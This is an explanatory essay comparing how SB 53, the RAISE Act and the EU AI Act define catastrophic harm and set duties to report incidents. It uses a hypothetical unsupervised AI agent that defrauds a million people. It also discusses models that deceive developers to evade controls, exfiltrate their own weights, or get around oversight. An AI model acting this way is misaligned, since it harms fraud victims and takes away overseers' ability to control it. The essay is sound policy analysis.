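A full reachability specification would also need a time horizon and a bound on the probability. SB 53 has neither, only the words "foreseeable and material". It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but it doesn't forbid developers to take those risks. These large developers choose their own thresholds for when a model is capable enough to be dangerous.

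### A million frauds of $2,000

Suppose an AI agent that nobody supervises defrauds a million people of $2,000 each. The list includes theft by false pretense, and the total loss is $2 billion, twice the threshold. But if each fraud is a separate incident, none of them counts, because each loss is only 1/500,000 of the threshold. A single cyberattack that caused $1.1 billion in damage would count, although the total harm would be just over half as large.

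The result depends on what counts as one incident, which SB 53 doesn't define. For example, the agent might commit 500 frauds in each of 2,000 runs, spread evenly over 100 days.

| What counts as one incident | Number of incidents | Loss per incident | Above $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each fraud | 1,000,000 | $2,000 | No |
| Each run | 2,000 | $1 million | No |
| Each day | 100 | $20 million | No |
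| The whole campaign | 1 | $2 billion | Yes |

One could reasonably count the whole campaign as a single incident. People call the theft of a million customers' records one data breach, and a million frauds that follow from one instruction or one fault in a model are linked at least as closely.

The bill's history counts against this argument. In July 2025, the definition covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The fraud campaign is easy to describe as a scheme, but the final law has only "a single incident". Courts often treat such a deletion as a sign that lawmakers didn't want the law to cover what the deleted words described. The committee's second analysis, from September 2025, fits that interpretation because it lists "narrowing and refining various definitions" among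 the changes made to address opponents' concerns.

No court or agency appears to have settled the question. California's Department of Technology must review some of the law's definitions every year. According to AGORA's archive copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that review covers only the terms for models and developers, not "catastrophic risk".

Lawyers also disagree about which harms must come from a "single incident". Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, which summarizes the same wording in New York's law, applies the phrase only to property damage, so deaths could add up across incidents. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) applies it to harm in general. This reading is more plausible because the list of weapons, crimes and loss of control is part of the same phrase. If the phrase didn't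 apply to deaths, the list wouldn't either, and the law would cover any way a model might contribute to more than 50 deaths, including bad medical advice.

In SB 53, the word "meaningful" could matter as much as "single". If a bored employee clicked "approve" before each fraud, the developer might argue that the agent had meaningful human oversight and that its conduct therefore wasn't on the law's list. Anthropic's testers let most of the dangerous commands through, and SB 53 doesn't specify what share a reviewer must catch for approval to count as meaningful.

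### New York's change of wording

New York's original definition of "critical harm" had no single-incident limit. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined it as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property. The harm had to come from a type of weapon on California's list, or from a model committing certain crimes with no meaningful human intervention. Without the single-incident limit, the agent could plausibly have caused critical harm with its 500,000th fraud, on day 50.

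That version also prohibited developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was closer to a reachability specification than SB 53 is, because it limited the risk itself, although the limit was not numerical.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, and an amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), replaced the original text before that text took effect. It uses California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including "a single incident", and drops the ban on deployment. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

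New York can settle what the phrase means more easily, because the amendment lets a new state office make rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting requirements. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that this office has opened registration for large developers. The office could issue a rule on when linked events count as one incident, or ask developers to report losses from related events together. It probably couldn't remove the word "single", since a rule can't override the law it implements.

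### Serious incidents and systemic risk in the EU

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a much lower threshold. It defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes: the death of even one person or serious harm to someone's health, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition sets no minimum monetary loss.

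A $2,000 fraud might not be serious harm to property by itself. But a malfunction can last for months, so it may be easier to treat a whole campaign of such frauds as one malfunction under the EU definition than as "a single incident" under California's. This argument is weaker if the agent did exactly what a criminal told it to do.

The word "irreversible" applies only to critical infrastructure. Taken literally, it would exclude almost every disruption, because engineers eventually restore power and water even after very bad failures. In MDP terms, a blackout is hardly ever a naturally absorbing state. A more sensible test may be whether the disruption had consequences that nobody could undo, such as the permanent loss of a hospital's records. A blackout that kills someone counts anyway because of the death.

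It also takes time to establish whether a loss is irreversible, as PocketOS found. The Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure, to report this kind of disruption within two days of learning of it. A company that waits to be sure could miss the deadline, so it should report any loss that might be irreversible.

The Act's rules on systemic risk cover gradual harm more fully. They apply to the most capable general-purpose models, whose providers must assess and mitigate risks that have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition of systemic risk doesn't mention an incident. The examples in the Act's preamble include harms that can build up slowly, such as disinformation and harmful bias, and the risk that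 one event sets off a chain reaction.

These rules don't cover all gradual harm, though. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the rules may not cover a fraud that an older model could commit equally well. The EU also requires providers to consider accumulating harm when they assess a model, but their duty to report still depends on a serious incident.

| Law | Harm that counts | Must it come from one event? | Usual deadline for a report |
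|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | 15 days |
| SB 53, final | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion | One incident | 15 days |
| RAISE Act, original | At least 100 people, or at least $1 billion | No | 72 hours |
| RAISE Act, amended | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion | One incident | 72 hours |
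| EU AI Act, serious incident | One death, or other serious harm of the listed kinds | An incident or malfunctioning | 2 to 15 days for high-risk systems |

### What triggers a report

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents": any harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of a model's weights that causes death or injury; and deception by a model to get around its developer's controls. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

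Only the last of these, deception of the developer, can require a report before anyone comes to harm. The deception has to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit it. An agent that copied its weights to a stranger's server without deceiving its developer wouldn't trigger a report until someone was hurt. The July draft covered any exfiltration of the weights, whether or not it injured anyone. That version was better for preventing catastrophes, because by the time of the first injury it may be too late to find every copy. The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models is closer to the July draft, since it has companies report serious cybersecurity breaches, including self-exfiltration, within five days.

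There is a good practical case for tying reports to incidents. A reporting deadline has to start on some day, and both states ask for the date of the incident in the report. Prosecutors also have to prove that a developer failed to report something, which is easier if the report concerns a specific event. In the committee's September analysis, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, says that developers must report "carefully defined" incidents.

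A total without a time limit would also be of little use to regulators. If a model had 200 million users and contributed to an average loss of $1 per user per year, the total would pass $1 billion in just over five years, even if the model did far more good than harm. The list of crimes would exclude many of these losses, but every popular product will eventually pass any threshold on a total that never resets.

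Concentrated harm is also arguably worse than the same amount spread over many incidents. Banks, police and courts already deal with $2,000 frauds, but a $2 billion attack in one afternoon might overwhelm the people who have to respond. This supports special rules for sudden disasters, but it is a weaker reason to ignore the frauds, since a million of them in 100 days could overwhelm a fraud department too.

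The main objection is that gradual harm, however large, may never trigger the duty to report. The definition also affects which risks developers study. An agent with a 1% chance of causing a $5 billion cyberattack has an expected cost of $50 million, one-fortieth of the $2 billion that the frauds are certain to cost. Yet a developer could assess the cyberattack, leave out the frauds and still comply with the law. The September analysis describes systemic risks from AI, such as job losses and harm to democracy, that don't come from single incidents. There seems to be little published debate about the phrase "single incident", and most of the concessions in that analysis concern other matters, such as which companies the bill covers, what they must publish and how large the fines can be.

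The single-incident limit leaves a smaller gap for erosion of oversight. If that erosion raises the chance of one incident that kills more than 50 people, that chance is a catastrophic risk under SB 53, however slowly it grew. A large developer's framework must also cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The limit still excludes harm that is never concentrated in one incident, as in the fraud example.

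Restoring "scheme, or course of conduct" would probably be the simplest way to cover the frauds. The phrase would combine losses that share a plan or method, but not unrelated losses that involve the same model. The developer might still not know the total, because victims complain to their banks and the police, who may not know which model the fraudsters used. A duty to report would work better if it began when a developer had good reason to suspect a large scheme, well before anyone could prove $1 billion in losses.

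Regular reports can track changes that have no obvious trigger. Both states already require large developers to submit summaries of their risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months, but these cover only catastrophic risk. New York lawmakers proposed a broader duty in October 2026, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Companies that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years would report every quarter how much of their AI research was automated. They would also have 72 hours to report a significant increase in a model's risk. Regulators could then track the growth of automation each quarter without having to decide at what level it becomes a catastrophe.
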